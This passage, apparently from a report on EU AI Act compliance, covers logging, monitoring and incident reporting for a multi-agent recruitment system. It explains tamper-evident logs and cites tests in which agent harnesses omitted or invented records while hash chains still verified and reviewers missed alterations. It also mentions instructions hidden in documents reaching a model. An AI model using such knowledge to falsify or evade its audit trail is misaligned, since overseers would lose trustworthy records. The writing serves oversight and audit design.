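| 10. CV opened or left unopened | Time of opening, or a note that the recruiter decided without it | Employer's monitoring |
| 11. Decision made | Decision, and whether it departs from the ranking | Employer's monitoring |
| 12. Case closed | Message sent to the applicant | Post-market monitoring |

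A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Recording the fingerprint of a CV identifies the CV without storing a copy of the CV in the log.

These 12 events record what happened to one applicant, but they don't reliably show changes to the system itself. The vendor should separately log each new release, edit to the rule gate, change of model by the supplier, and change of settings by the employer. There will be perhaps a few dozen of these changes a year, so logging them will take almost no extra storage.

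The per-application events can still reveal a change of purpose. If the employer entered its existing staff's details into the system to decide whom to dismiss, event 1 would show a batch of applications with no open vacancy. The vendor would want to know about this use, because it sold the system for recruitment and dismissals would be outside the intended purpose.

### One record

The record below is event 7 for an applicant whose score the checking agent disputed.

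| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event | A06731-07 |
| Application | A06731 (the employer holds the key to the name) |
| Time | 2028-03-02T09:26:53.418Z |
| Source | Checking agent |
| Type and severity | Check completed, disagrees; warning |
| Release | 2028.03 |
| Model requested | Supplier's dated version of 15 November 2027 |
| Model used | The same |
| Inputs | CV (by fingerprint), profile from event 3, score from event 5 |
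| Result | Score of 41 disputed: CV lists parental leave, profile shows an unexplained gap |

In the ISO draft, a log entry usually contains the time, source, type, severity and content. The source has to identify one particular agent. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) also includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents.

Two further features come from software development. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose a log format for agents that write code. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered, which can differ when the supplier of a hosted model redirects requests to another version. The format also links each agent's log to the outcome it affected. In the recruitment system, the application number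 provides this link, and without it a reviewer could not connect thousands of scores with decisions.

### Storage, and what a reviewer can reconstruct

A record like this one takes about 2 KB. With 40,000 applications a year and 12 events each, the records take up 0.96 GB a year. Keeping the full prompt and reply with every event would raise each record to about 50 KB and the annual total to 24 GB.

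| What the vendor keeps | Size per year | What a reviewer can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Short records only | 0.96 GB | The steps, the release, the score, the flag and the decision |
| Short records, plus full text for events 3, 5 and 7 | 6.72 GB | Also what each of the three agents read and wrote |
| Full text for every event | 24 GB | Also everything passed between steps and shown to the recruiter |

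Even 24 GB fits on a cheap memory stick, so storage cost is a weak reason to keep less. The stronger reason is that full prompts would put several copies of every applicant's CV into the log.

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey of trading agents, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a good test of whether a log is detailed enough. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single decision from the records alone: its inputs, the context the agent retrieved, its tool calls, its output and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed recorded everything needed. More studies recorded the agent's own reasoning than any other item, and the survey treats that reasoning as a claim to test.

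Short records pass this test only if the missing information is available from other sources. The scoring prompt is the same for every applicant in a release, so the vendor can store it once and rebuild the full prompt from the release number, the criteria and the applicant's profile. To check the profile, however, the reviewer needs the original CV, which the employer may have deleted. The vendor and the employer should therefore keep the CVs for at least as long as the logs that refer to them.

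A full-text log shows exactly what the scoring agent read, but not why the model scored it 41, and rerunning the request may give a different score. A fault can still be hard to find even with a complete transcript. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, in which the best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

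The middle option is probably best for the recruitment system. Unexplained errors are most likely in the agents' readings and judgements, and the other nine events are simple enough for a short record.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) gives the deployer the same duty. In both cases EU or national law, particularly data protection law, can provide otherwise.

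Six months is a short time to keep recruitment logs. The employer may take three months to fill a post, and a rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until much later. In France, applicants have five years to sue after discovering discrimination. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the opening pages of prEN 18229-1 require the provider to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. An applicant who loses the chance of a job to a wrong score may well suffer irreversible harm, because the employer has hired someone else.

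The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Replacing names with application numbers reduces the privacy risk, but the records are still personal data as long as the employer can link them to people. Even short records can reveal private details. The sample record mentions parental leave, and a similar one might mention an illness. The logs also show how quickly each recruiter works, and the employer should not use them to measure performance without telling the recruiters.

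The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping applicants' data, so it will rarely require the vendor to delete logs before six months. During that time, the vendor can generally refuse to delete an applicant's data from the logs, because the GDPR makes an exception for data that a company must keep by law. After six months, the vendor needs another reason to keep it, such as the period for bringing legal claims. A sensible schedule would delete the full text after six months and keep the short records for longer, with a written justification. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, describes a similar approach in the ISO draft, which reserves long-term storage for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes.

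### Who holds the logs

The duties in Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the company's control. If the vendor hosts the system, the vendor holds the logs, and the employer may have none to keep. If the system runs on the employer's servers, the employer holds the logs, and the vendor may have no data for its post-market monitoring.

Under either arrangement, the employer still has to monitor the system and the vendor still has to know how it performs. Their contract should give the employer a readable copy of the logged events about its own applicants and recruiters, and give the vendor the data it needs to detect faults. The contract also has to define their roles under the GDPR. A vendor that processes applications on the employer's instructions is usually a processor, but it probably becomes responsible in its own right when it analyses the same logs to meet its duties under the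 AI Act.

### A monitoring plan with thresholds

Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, to check whether the system still meets the requirements. The provider bases this work on the monitoring plan in its technical documentation.

The Act sets no thresholds, so the vendor must choose its own. A plan that promises to "review the logs regularly" would be hard to fail and of little use. The plan for the recruitment system might include these weekly measures:

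| Measure | Usual level | Alert | Who acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that the checking agent disputes | 4% | Above 6% | Vendor |
| CVs with more than a tenth of the text left out of the profile | 2% | Above 4% | Vendor |
| Requests answered by a model other than the one requested | None | Any | Vendor |
| Flagged applicants rejected with the CV unopened | None | Any | Employer |

The employer receives about 770 applications a week, so a dispute rate of 4% means about 31 disputed scores. That number varies by chance, so an alert set at 5% would give the vendor about four false alarms a year. An alert at 6% would give roughly one every six years, but would miss smaller faults.

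Averages also hide faults that affect few people. If a new release misread the CVs of one applicant in a hundred, it would add at most eight disputed scores a week, and the total would usually stay below the 6% threshold. The vendor should calculate the same measures separately for each type of job and CV layout, using longer periods where the numbers are small.

Under Article 26(5), the employer must pass relevant information from its own monitoring to the vendor. If the employer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

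### When an incident is serious

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. For a recruitment system, such a breach is by far the most likely of these.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority in the member state where it happened. It has to do so as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest dates run from the day on which the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

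- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", such as one company committing the same breach in at least three member states at once.

A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

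For recruitment systems, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 start in practice on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone these articles, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a recruitment system high-risk do not apply until that date.

### An incident from alert to report

Suppose that on 1 March 2028 the vendor puts release 2028.03 into service. An engineer has reworded the parsing agent's prompt so that the agent ignores CV entries without an employer's name. The engineer meant to remove hobbies, but the change also removes parental leave. This leaves an unexplained gap in the CV, and the scoring agent lowers the score.

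On Monday 6 March the weekly figures show 60 disputed scores out of 770, or 7.8%, which triggers the alert. An analyst splits the figures by release. The old release handled 220 applications, with 9 disputed scores (4%), and the new one handled 550, with 51 (9%). Because each record includes the release number, the analyst has narrowed the search to one change within minutes.

On Tuesday 7 March the analyst reads the checking agent's reasons, many of which mention parental leave, and compares the profiles with the original CVs. Running the old parsing prompt on the same CVs restores the entries missing from the profiles. The vendor informs the employer, which stops using the system that day and notifies the authority.

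The new release has now handled 770 applications, 62 of them from people who listed parental leave. The checking agent flagged 41 of those 62 and missed 21. The short records identify only the 41, so the vendor has to find the other 21 by searching the original CVs, which the employer still has. Recruiters had already rejected 30 of the 62 applicants, and event 10 shows that nobody had opened 24 of those 30 applicants' CVs.

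The companies' lawyers could argue for weeks about whether these rejections were unlawful. More women than men take parental leave, so the fault may amount to indirect sex discrimination, but some of the 30 might have been rejected anyway. The vendor should report without waiting for the answer. It knew on 7 March that the system had probably contributed to discriminatory rejections, so the general deadline is 22 March. If employers in three member states were using the same release, the deadline could be 9 March, so the vendor sends an incomplete report that day.

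Under Article 73, the provider must also investigate without delay, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The vendor therefore saves a copy of the release, its prompts and its logs, and sends the report before restoring the old prompt.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report and must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. On 14 March it sends the vendor a reasoned request under Article 21, which entitles the authority to the documentation needed to show that the system complies and to the logs under the vendor's control. If the employer held the logs, the authority would have to ask the employer for them, and the employer must cooperate under Article 26.

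The vendor gives the authority access to all 9,240 events from the seven days the faulty release was in use, plus a week of events from the previous release for comparison. The short records for the faulty release take up only about 18 MB. The vendor includes the key to the event types, and its full report cites an event number for each statement, so the authority can check the report against the records. The employer reassesses the 62 applicants and contacts the 30 whom its recruiters rejected.

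Under the vendor's ordinary schedule, the full text from 1 March would be deleted on 1 September. The vendor has to suspend that deletion for the affected applications until the investigation and any legal claims are over.

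## Making logs complete and hard to alter

In the March 2028 incident, the authority learned from the vendor's own log that nobody had opened the CVs of 24 rejected applicants. The vendor found the fault on 7 March and received the authority's request a week later. In that week, it could have changed the 24 entries from "left unopened" to "opened".

Article 12 does little to prevent this, because it requires the system to record events automatically but does not require that later changes to the records be detectable. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 cover attacks by unauthorised third parties, not changes a vendor makes to its own log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) points out that Article 12 also does not specify which records settle a given claim. A vendor can log 480,000 events a year and still be unable to prove that a recruiter looked at every rejection.

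### Hash chains

The CV fingerprints in the recruitment log come from a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common choice, produces a 32-byte code. The same data always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code.

In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code for the previous entry. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a typical chain:

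hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry in a fixed format, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, and ‖ joins the two end to end. The chain begins with a fixed value, h₀. If somebody changes an entry, its code and every later code no longer match.

In a toy example, the system calculates each new code by multiplying the previous code by 7, adding a number for the new entry and keeping the last two digits. The starting value is 10, and the log has three entries about one applicant: a score of 41, the checking agent's disagreement with that score (2; agreement would be 1), and a rejection (9).

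| Entry | Original code | After someone changes "disputed" to "agreed" | After the operator recalculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Check | 79 | 79, but the entry now gives 78 | 78 |
| Rejection | 62 | 62 | 55 |

A reader who repeats the calculation will notice the change in the third column. The last column passes every check because the operator rebuilt the chain from the altered entry onwards. Only someone who kept the original final code, 62, can tell that the history has changed. A computer could rebuild a real chain of 480,000 short records in a few seconds.

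### Digital signatures

A signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this data. If the vendor signs the final code of the chain every day, a hacker without the private key cannot rebuild the chain unnoticed.

The vendor can still alter the log because it has the key. Append-only logs, which let the software add entries but not change old ones, have a similar weakness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs such a log itself, readers still have to trust the operator.

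*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes two ways the holder of a signing key can cheat. The holder can drop records before signing them, or keep two validly signed versions of the history and show each to a different reader. The employer and the authority would discover the second only if they compared the versions they had received.

### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

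A Merkle tree summarises many records in one code, called the root, which changes if any record changes. To compute the root, the program hashes each record, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code is left.

To prove that one record belongs to the tree, the vendor supplies the record and the neighbouring code at each level. The reader recalculates the path up to the root and compares the result. A year of the employer's events needs a tree with 19 levels, which holds up to 524,288 records, because 18 levels hold only 262,144. Each proof therefore needs 19 codes, or 608 bytes. In Beshane's measurements, checking such a proof in a tree of 100,000 records took about 4 microseconds, and building and signing the tree took 97 milliseconds. The vendor could use such a proof to show one rejected applicant that their record is the original without revealing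 anybody else's.

The root is useful against a dishonest vendor only if someone else has a copy. A checkpoint is a copy of the root, or of the chain's final code, fixed at a known time. *Mandato* (2026) proposes having an outside service timestamp the checkpoints. eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic signatures and related services, presumes that the timestamped data is intact if the service is a qualified trust service provider. The vendor sends only the 32-byte root, so the service never receives an applicant's data.

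The employer could also hold the checkpoints, but it shouldn't be the only holder. After an incident like the one in March, the vendor and the employer may both want the log to show that recruiters opened every CV, whether or not they did.

The vendor can still rewrite any event that no checkpoint covers yet, so the time between checkpoints matters. The recruitment system logs about 1,300 events a day, or 55 an hour, so hourly checkpoints would leave far fewer events exposed than daily ones. In the system Shaw tested, up to several hundred events were waiting for a checkpoint at a time.

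The vendor plans to delete the full text of prompts and replies after six months, but deleting text from inside a chained entry would break the chain. *Mandato* avoids this by putting a hash of sensitive content in the entry instead of the content itself. As Beshane warns, a hash does not hide content that is easy to guess, because anyone can hash every score from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The vendor should therefore hash each text together with a random value, and delete the text and the value at the same time.

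"Tamper-evident" describes such logs more accurately than "tamper-proof", the term vendors sometimes use to advertise them. The vendor can still change its log, but a checkpoint holder can detect the change.

### Integrity is not completeness

These techniques protect integrity (nobody has altered the recorded entries) but not completeness (the system recorded every relevant event). *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which combines hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints on a blockchain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* states that an auditor can verify both properties from the log and its checkpoints, but an unrecorded event leaves no inconsistency in either.

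*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes false records in a coding agent's log. The log is written by the agent's harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in the other 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

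The same fault occurs by accident in ordinary software. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If a reply contains three, the harness rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness's records lacked calls the model had made, and nothing in them showed a gap.

Reviewers cannot be relied on to notice altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the AI examiner with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

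Numbering log entries reveals some omissions. In *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for logging groups of agents, each monitored channel numbers its entries, so a missing entry leaves a gap. The recruitment system already numbers its 12 events, so an application with events 6 and 8 but no event 7 would show a gap. Numbering would not reveal an application that was never logged.

### Comparing the log with a record from elsewhere

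As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose a second record that the harness cannot write to. Their record captures the traffic between the harness and the model, the processes that the harness starts and the files that it changes. They then compare it with the log to find items that the log omitted, which appear only in the second record, and items that the harness fabricated or changed, which appear only in the log.

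In 84 runs with rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, this comparison detected 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test detected 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it applied only the exemptions named in advance. All the agents were doing short coding tasks, so the figures may not apply to recruitment.

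Comparing the log with an outside record fails if the operator can rewrite both. The model's supplier can help because it may keep its own copy of every call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the outside record exactly.

For the recruitment system, several outside records may already exist:

| Outside record | Who writes it | Events it can check |
|---|---|---|
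| Applications received | The employer's careers site | 1 |
| Calls to the language model | The model's supplier | 3 to 7 |
| CVs opened | The employer's document server | 10 |
| Messages sent to applicants | The employer's mail gateway | 12 |

If the careers site forwarded 3,400 applications in March and the log has only 3,388 entries for event 1, the vendor has to find out what happened to the other 12 applicants. Comparing the log with the mail gateway's records can also reveal rejection messages that were logged but never delivered, which means those applicants are still waiting.

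These outside records are incomplete. The supplier's copy shows what the parsing agent's model received, but not whether the file converter had already dropped a page of the CV. No outside record covers what the rule gate did, but because the gate is fixed code, an auditor can rerun it on the recorded input and check that it gives the same result.

### What makes a claim auditable

Better records do not help if the claim itself is too vague to test. Zhao and colleagues borrow a principle from professional auditing, where the auditor has to establish before accepting the work that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. They call a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

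- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records needed, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule.

All four must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. Otherwise, a company that finds an awkward email in its records could decide that the policy never applied to it.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is **contradicted** if the records establish at least one violation. If the violation is a missing item, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant time. The claim is **supported** if the evidence shows that the records cover every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise, the claim is **undecidable**, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

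This makes a claim much harder to support than to contradict. One email sent without approval disproves "a person approves every email", but a thousand approved emails do not prove it if an unapproved one might have gone unrecorded.

### Three conditions for agents

Financial auditors already deal with missing records and approvals. Zhao and colleagues argue that agents make both problems worse, because an agent often writes the only record of its actions and of its own approvals. They set three conditions.

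The first is coverage, which means the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. The proof compares two histories. In one, an agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves only "undecidable". A mail gateway that records email c makes it possible to tell the two histories apart.

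Authorisation is the next condition. If the policy requires a person to approve each action, an independent record must show both the approval and the details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. A click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window is not enough, because the agent's software wrote the record and may not have recorded what the person was approving. One approval may cover a batch if it identifies everything in it. Zhao and colleagues think this may be better than separate clicks, which can encourage people to approve without looking.

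If a recruiter using the recruitment system rejects 30 applicants at once, the approval should list their application numbers, the decision on each, and a fingerprint of the ranking the recruiter saw. If the scoring agent later changes the ranking, the old approval will no longer match it.

Finally, an auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. Leaving an email out of the log doesn't change the signed entries or a checkpoint of them, so an auditor can never conclude "supported" from signatures and checkpoints alone.

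These are minimum conditions, and the proofs use a simplified model in which the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The 14 invented sentences in the tests by Dai and colleagues show that software can do both, which is another reason to compare records in both directions.

### The email case

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues replace this with a narrower, auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, each such email needs a permission from the firm's authorisation server, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the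 email.

The auditor uses the agent's log, the server's record of grants and the mail gateway's record of deliveries. The case covers five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | The claim is undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| B | An email with the same recipient and attachment in all three records, approved three seconds before the agent sent it | This email complies, but the rest of March is still open |
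| C | An email to a press address with a confirmation in the chat window, but no grant in the server's complete record | The claim is contradicted |
| D | An email without a grant reference, from an hour for which the firm has lost the server's record | Undecidable for this email, because a grant may have existed |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the account |

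State C shows why the details of an approval matter. Someone clicked "confirm", and the firm could honestly describe that as approval, but the policy required a grant for this specific recipient and attachment. In state D, reporting a violation would be a mistake, although losing the record is itself a failure. In state E, the signed log passes verification even though one email is missing from it.

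The method has not yet been tested on real records. Zhao and colleagues ran no agent and left their proposed test for later. Their independent writers are other teams in the same firm, so an outside authority would have good reason to give those teams' records less weight than records from another company.

### "A recruiter reviews every rejection"

The employer in the recruitment example might make this claim to applicants or to an authority. It does not define a review or a rejection, and it names no period and no record. An auditable version could look like this:

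| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Rejection policy, version 2. Before rejecting an applicant, a signed-in recruiter opens the original CV on the document server and then approves the rejection. The approval names the applicant, the job and the decision. An applicant whom nobody has invited when the vacancy closes counts as rejected. |
| Actions and period | All rejections from 1 to 31 March 2028 |
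| Records and writers | Applications and vacancy closings (careers site); CV openings (document server); approvals (the employer's sign-in server); events 1 to 12 (the vendor's system) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if one rejected applicant has no earlier CV opening, or no matching approval, in a complete record. Supported if the records account for every application and every rejection has both. Otherwise undecidable, with the missing record named. |

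The March incident contradicts this claim. The vendor's event 10 shows that recruiters rejected 24 applicants without opening their CVs in the vendor's system. If the document server's record is complete for those days and shows no openings either, any one of the 24 cases is enough to disprove the claim. If the employer had lost that record, this evidence could not settle the claim, because recruiters might have opened the CVs directly on the server.

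The definition of rejection probably matters most. If 300 people apply and the recruiter fills the post after reading the first 50 applications, nobody has reviewed the other 250, so the employer cannot truthfully claim that a recruiter reviews every rejection. It could make a narrower claim about the applicants the checking agent flagged, and keep the records to prove it.

Even a supported verdict would show only that a recruiter opened the CV and approved the rejection, not that they read the CV or understood the score.

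### Refusing to act without a record

A log can lose records when a database crashes, even if no one tampers with it. One solution is to hold each action until its record is saved. Shaw tested this design in a service called Oathpost, which an agent's software must query before each tool call. The service checks the call against the operator's rules, writes its decision to a hash chain in a database, and returns the decision only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error instead.

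Depending on its setting, the agent's software then either does not carry out the call ("fail closed") or carries it out and saves a note that the call had no recorded decision ("fail open"). Oathpost fails open unless the operator sets it to fail closed.

Shaw ran the service 70 times and caused a fault in most runs, such as a database crash, a broken network connection or a full disk. Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, and each decision appeared in the chain exactly once. For comparison, Shaw crashed the database while using a faster setting that confirms entries before they reach the disk. Seven decisions were lost over five runs, but the chains still passed verification because the missing entries were the newest.

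The chain records the service's decisions, so it can't be read as a list of what the agents did. The service recorded 287 decisions for requests that never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting. The recruitment log avoids confusing decisions with actions by recording the decision to reject (event 11) separately from the message to the applicant (event 12).

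The guarantee slows the system. Writing the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision at low load. One customer's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99% of them within half a second, though this ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 across repeated tests. In Beshane's separate prototype, waiting for the disk cut throughput from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. Both researchers used a single computer, so the exact figures matter less than the overall slowdown.

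Speed is not an obstacle for the recruitment system, which records 480,000 events a year, or one every 66 seconds on average. Even if all 40,000 applications arrived on one day, the system would log fewer than six events a second.

Reduced availability is the more serious drawback, because the system now stops whenever its log is unavailable. In Shaw's tests most faults lasted 20 seconds, and the service refused nearly all requests during most of the database faults. It usually recovered within a second of the repair. If the recruitment log were unavailable for 0.1% of the year, about 40 applications would have to wait. A short delay in scoring harms hardly anyone, so the scoring agent, the rule gate and the rejection step should all fail closed.

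The careers site should still accept applications when the log is down, because an applicant turned away five minutes before the deadline may lose the chance of a job. It should save the CV with a note that event 1 is missing, and pass it on when the log is working again. The right balance also depends on the type of high-risk system. A system that prioritises emergency calls should probably keep working without its log, because a missing record is less harmful than an unanswered call.

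Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it, and the tests covered only accidental faults, not a dishonest operator. The design also assumes that every action goes through the service. Fail-closed logging therefore complements outside checkpoints and records but cannot replace them.

### Competing log formats

Several groups are drafting standard formats for agents' logs, mostly through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They disagree mainly about who should write and hold the records.

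In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that users, agents and outside services each record their own part, with the records linked by a shared identifier. They accept that an agent's record of its own actions would not prevent it from later denying them to an outsider. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, would give the records to an independent custodian that also checks their sequence for gaps. In the AGTP-LOG draft at the IETF (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge its own history.

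Another IETF (2026) draft proposes recording decisions rather than actions, because when somebody refuses permission, there is no action to log. Event 10 in the recruitment log solves a similar problem for unopened CVs.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) comes closest to a ready-made format, with fixed fields, a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. Sharif presents it as addressing requirements of the AI Act. According to Shaw, the November version also requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness. Such a statement makes the signer answerable for a false claim, but it doesn't reveal a missing event. Kainan and Hershman likewise say of their own format for coding agents that a valid signature doesn't show that the record includes every relevant fact or that its contents are true.

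None of these formats has legal force, and following one gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Internet-Drafts expire after six months, and the IETF allows people to cite them only as work in progress. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session in May 2026 aimed at forming a working group, but no such group existed by late November.

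The vendor does not have to choose a log format yet. Hash chains, outside checkpoints and comparisons with other records work with any of the formats, and the vendor can convert its log later if it records from the first day which applicants and decisions each approval covers.

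## Dividing the work among several agents

A single language model could read a CV and return a score in one step. The recruitment vendor uses three agents and a rule gate instead, so it has four components to document, log and test. The extra work is justified only if dividing the task helps the system meet the Act's requirements.

| Component | What it can help with | New burden |
|---|---|---|
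| Parsing agent | Traceability: a reviewer can compare the extracted profile with the CV. Robustness: the scoring agent receives fixed fields instead of free text. | The scoring agent never receives what the parsing agent drops. |
| Scoring agent | Accuracy: the vendor can change one field in a profile and measure the effect on the score. | The vendor must retest it whenever the parsing changes. |
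| Checking agent | Robustness: a second reading catches some errors. Oversight: flags direct recruiters to doubtful scores. | It raises false alarms and adds another prompt and model to assess. |
| Rule gate | Oversight: fixed code blocks forbidden outcomes and gives the same result every time. | Somebody must keep the rules current. |

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a similar working system, in which a coordinating agent and four sub-agents check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The system never passes raw documents to the language model. An extraction stage picks out the fields that the check needs, and another component removes personal data from them. This makes it harder for instructions hidden in a document to reach the model, although a crafted value in a permitted field still can. The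 drawback was that cases that depended on anything outside those fields went to a person.

Their experience also shows how fixed rules become outdated. The bank's compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but the agents kept applying the old policy because a reviewer had not yet approved the new document. Internal audit found the error, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The recruitment vendor would have the same problem if an employer dropped a degree requirement on Monday and the rule gate enforced it until Thursday. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a newer policy is waiting for approval.

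### When several agents are one system

The Act defines an AI system but gives no rule for counting systems that work together. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that if the joint output of several AI systems materially influences a decision about a person, the combination counts as a single system for high-risk classification. The draft explicitly includes agents that interact through linked actions. Under this rule, a provider cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a product into modules that would each qualify for an exemption alone.

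A preparatory function can be exempt if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision. The parsing agent is not exempt because the scoring agent uses the profile it produces. An agent that books rooms for applicants the recruiter has already invited would probably be exempt.

The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The draft covers only classification, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for a combination of agents that nobody sells as one product.

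Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, illustrates that gap with a hypothetical hospital that links four systems from different vendors. The first rates each patient's risk before surgery. Its rating influences the second system's advice on anaesthetics and the third system's alarm thresholds on the ward. The fourth allocates beds. The first vendor then retrains its system on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly people. On its own, this update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward alarms were calibrated to the old ratings and may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed them. Schnurr finds no clear rule for deciding where the modification occurred or who is responsible.

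An employer that bought parsing, scoring and checking tools from three firms and connected them itself would face a similar problem. Under the Commission's approach, the combination would be one high-risk system. The Act does not address this case directly, but the employer would probably be the system's provider because it assembled the system and put it into service for its own use.

### Who is the provider when parts come from several firms

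The recruitment vendor's position is simpler because it sells the whole system under its own name, which makes it the provider even if it buys the parsing agent from another company. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official online copy of the amended text, sets out its suppliers' obligations to it. The vendor must have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services and components, as well as with its model's supplier. It should use these agreements to require the application number on every message and advance notice of every change.

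A vendor does not need a written agreement with the publisher of a free, open-source file converter. The exception for open-source tools does not cover general-purpose AI models, so a vendor that downloads an open language model apparently needs a written agreement with a developer it may never have contacted. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, but they would be voluntary.

A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, which is likely to be common with general-purpose assistants. As Schnurr explains, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a licensed assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear what happens if HR staff merely ask the assistant to summarise CVs or compare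 candidates. An assistant with access to company systems might even rank applicants as part of a broader task, without anyone having decided to use it for recruitment. Article 25 fits that case badly because it is written for cases where somebody changed the purpose.

The draft guidelines place part of the responsibility on the assistant's provider. If the provider's documents describe the product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not help a provider that markets the product for recruitment.

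The rule on written agreements with suppliers does not include the exemption for providers that clearly rule out high-risk use. Before the Omnibus, Schnurr asked whether such a provider would still have to help if its system became a component of a high-risk product, and the question remains open under the amended text. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. In May 2026, the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

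### When changing a part requires a new assessment

A substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, requires a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

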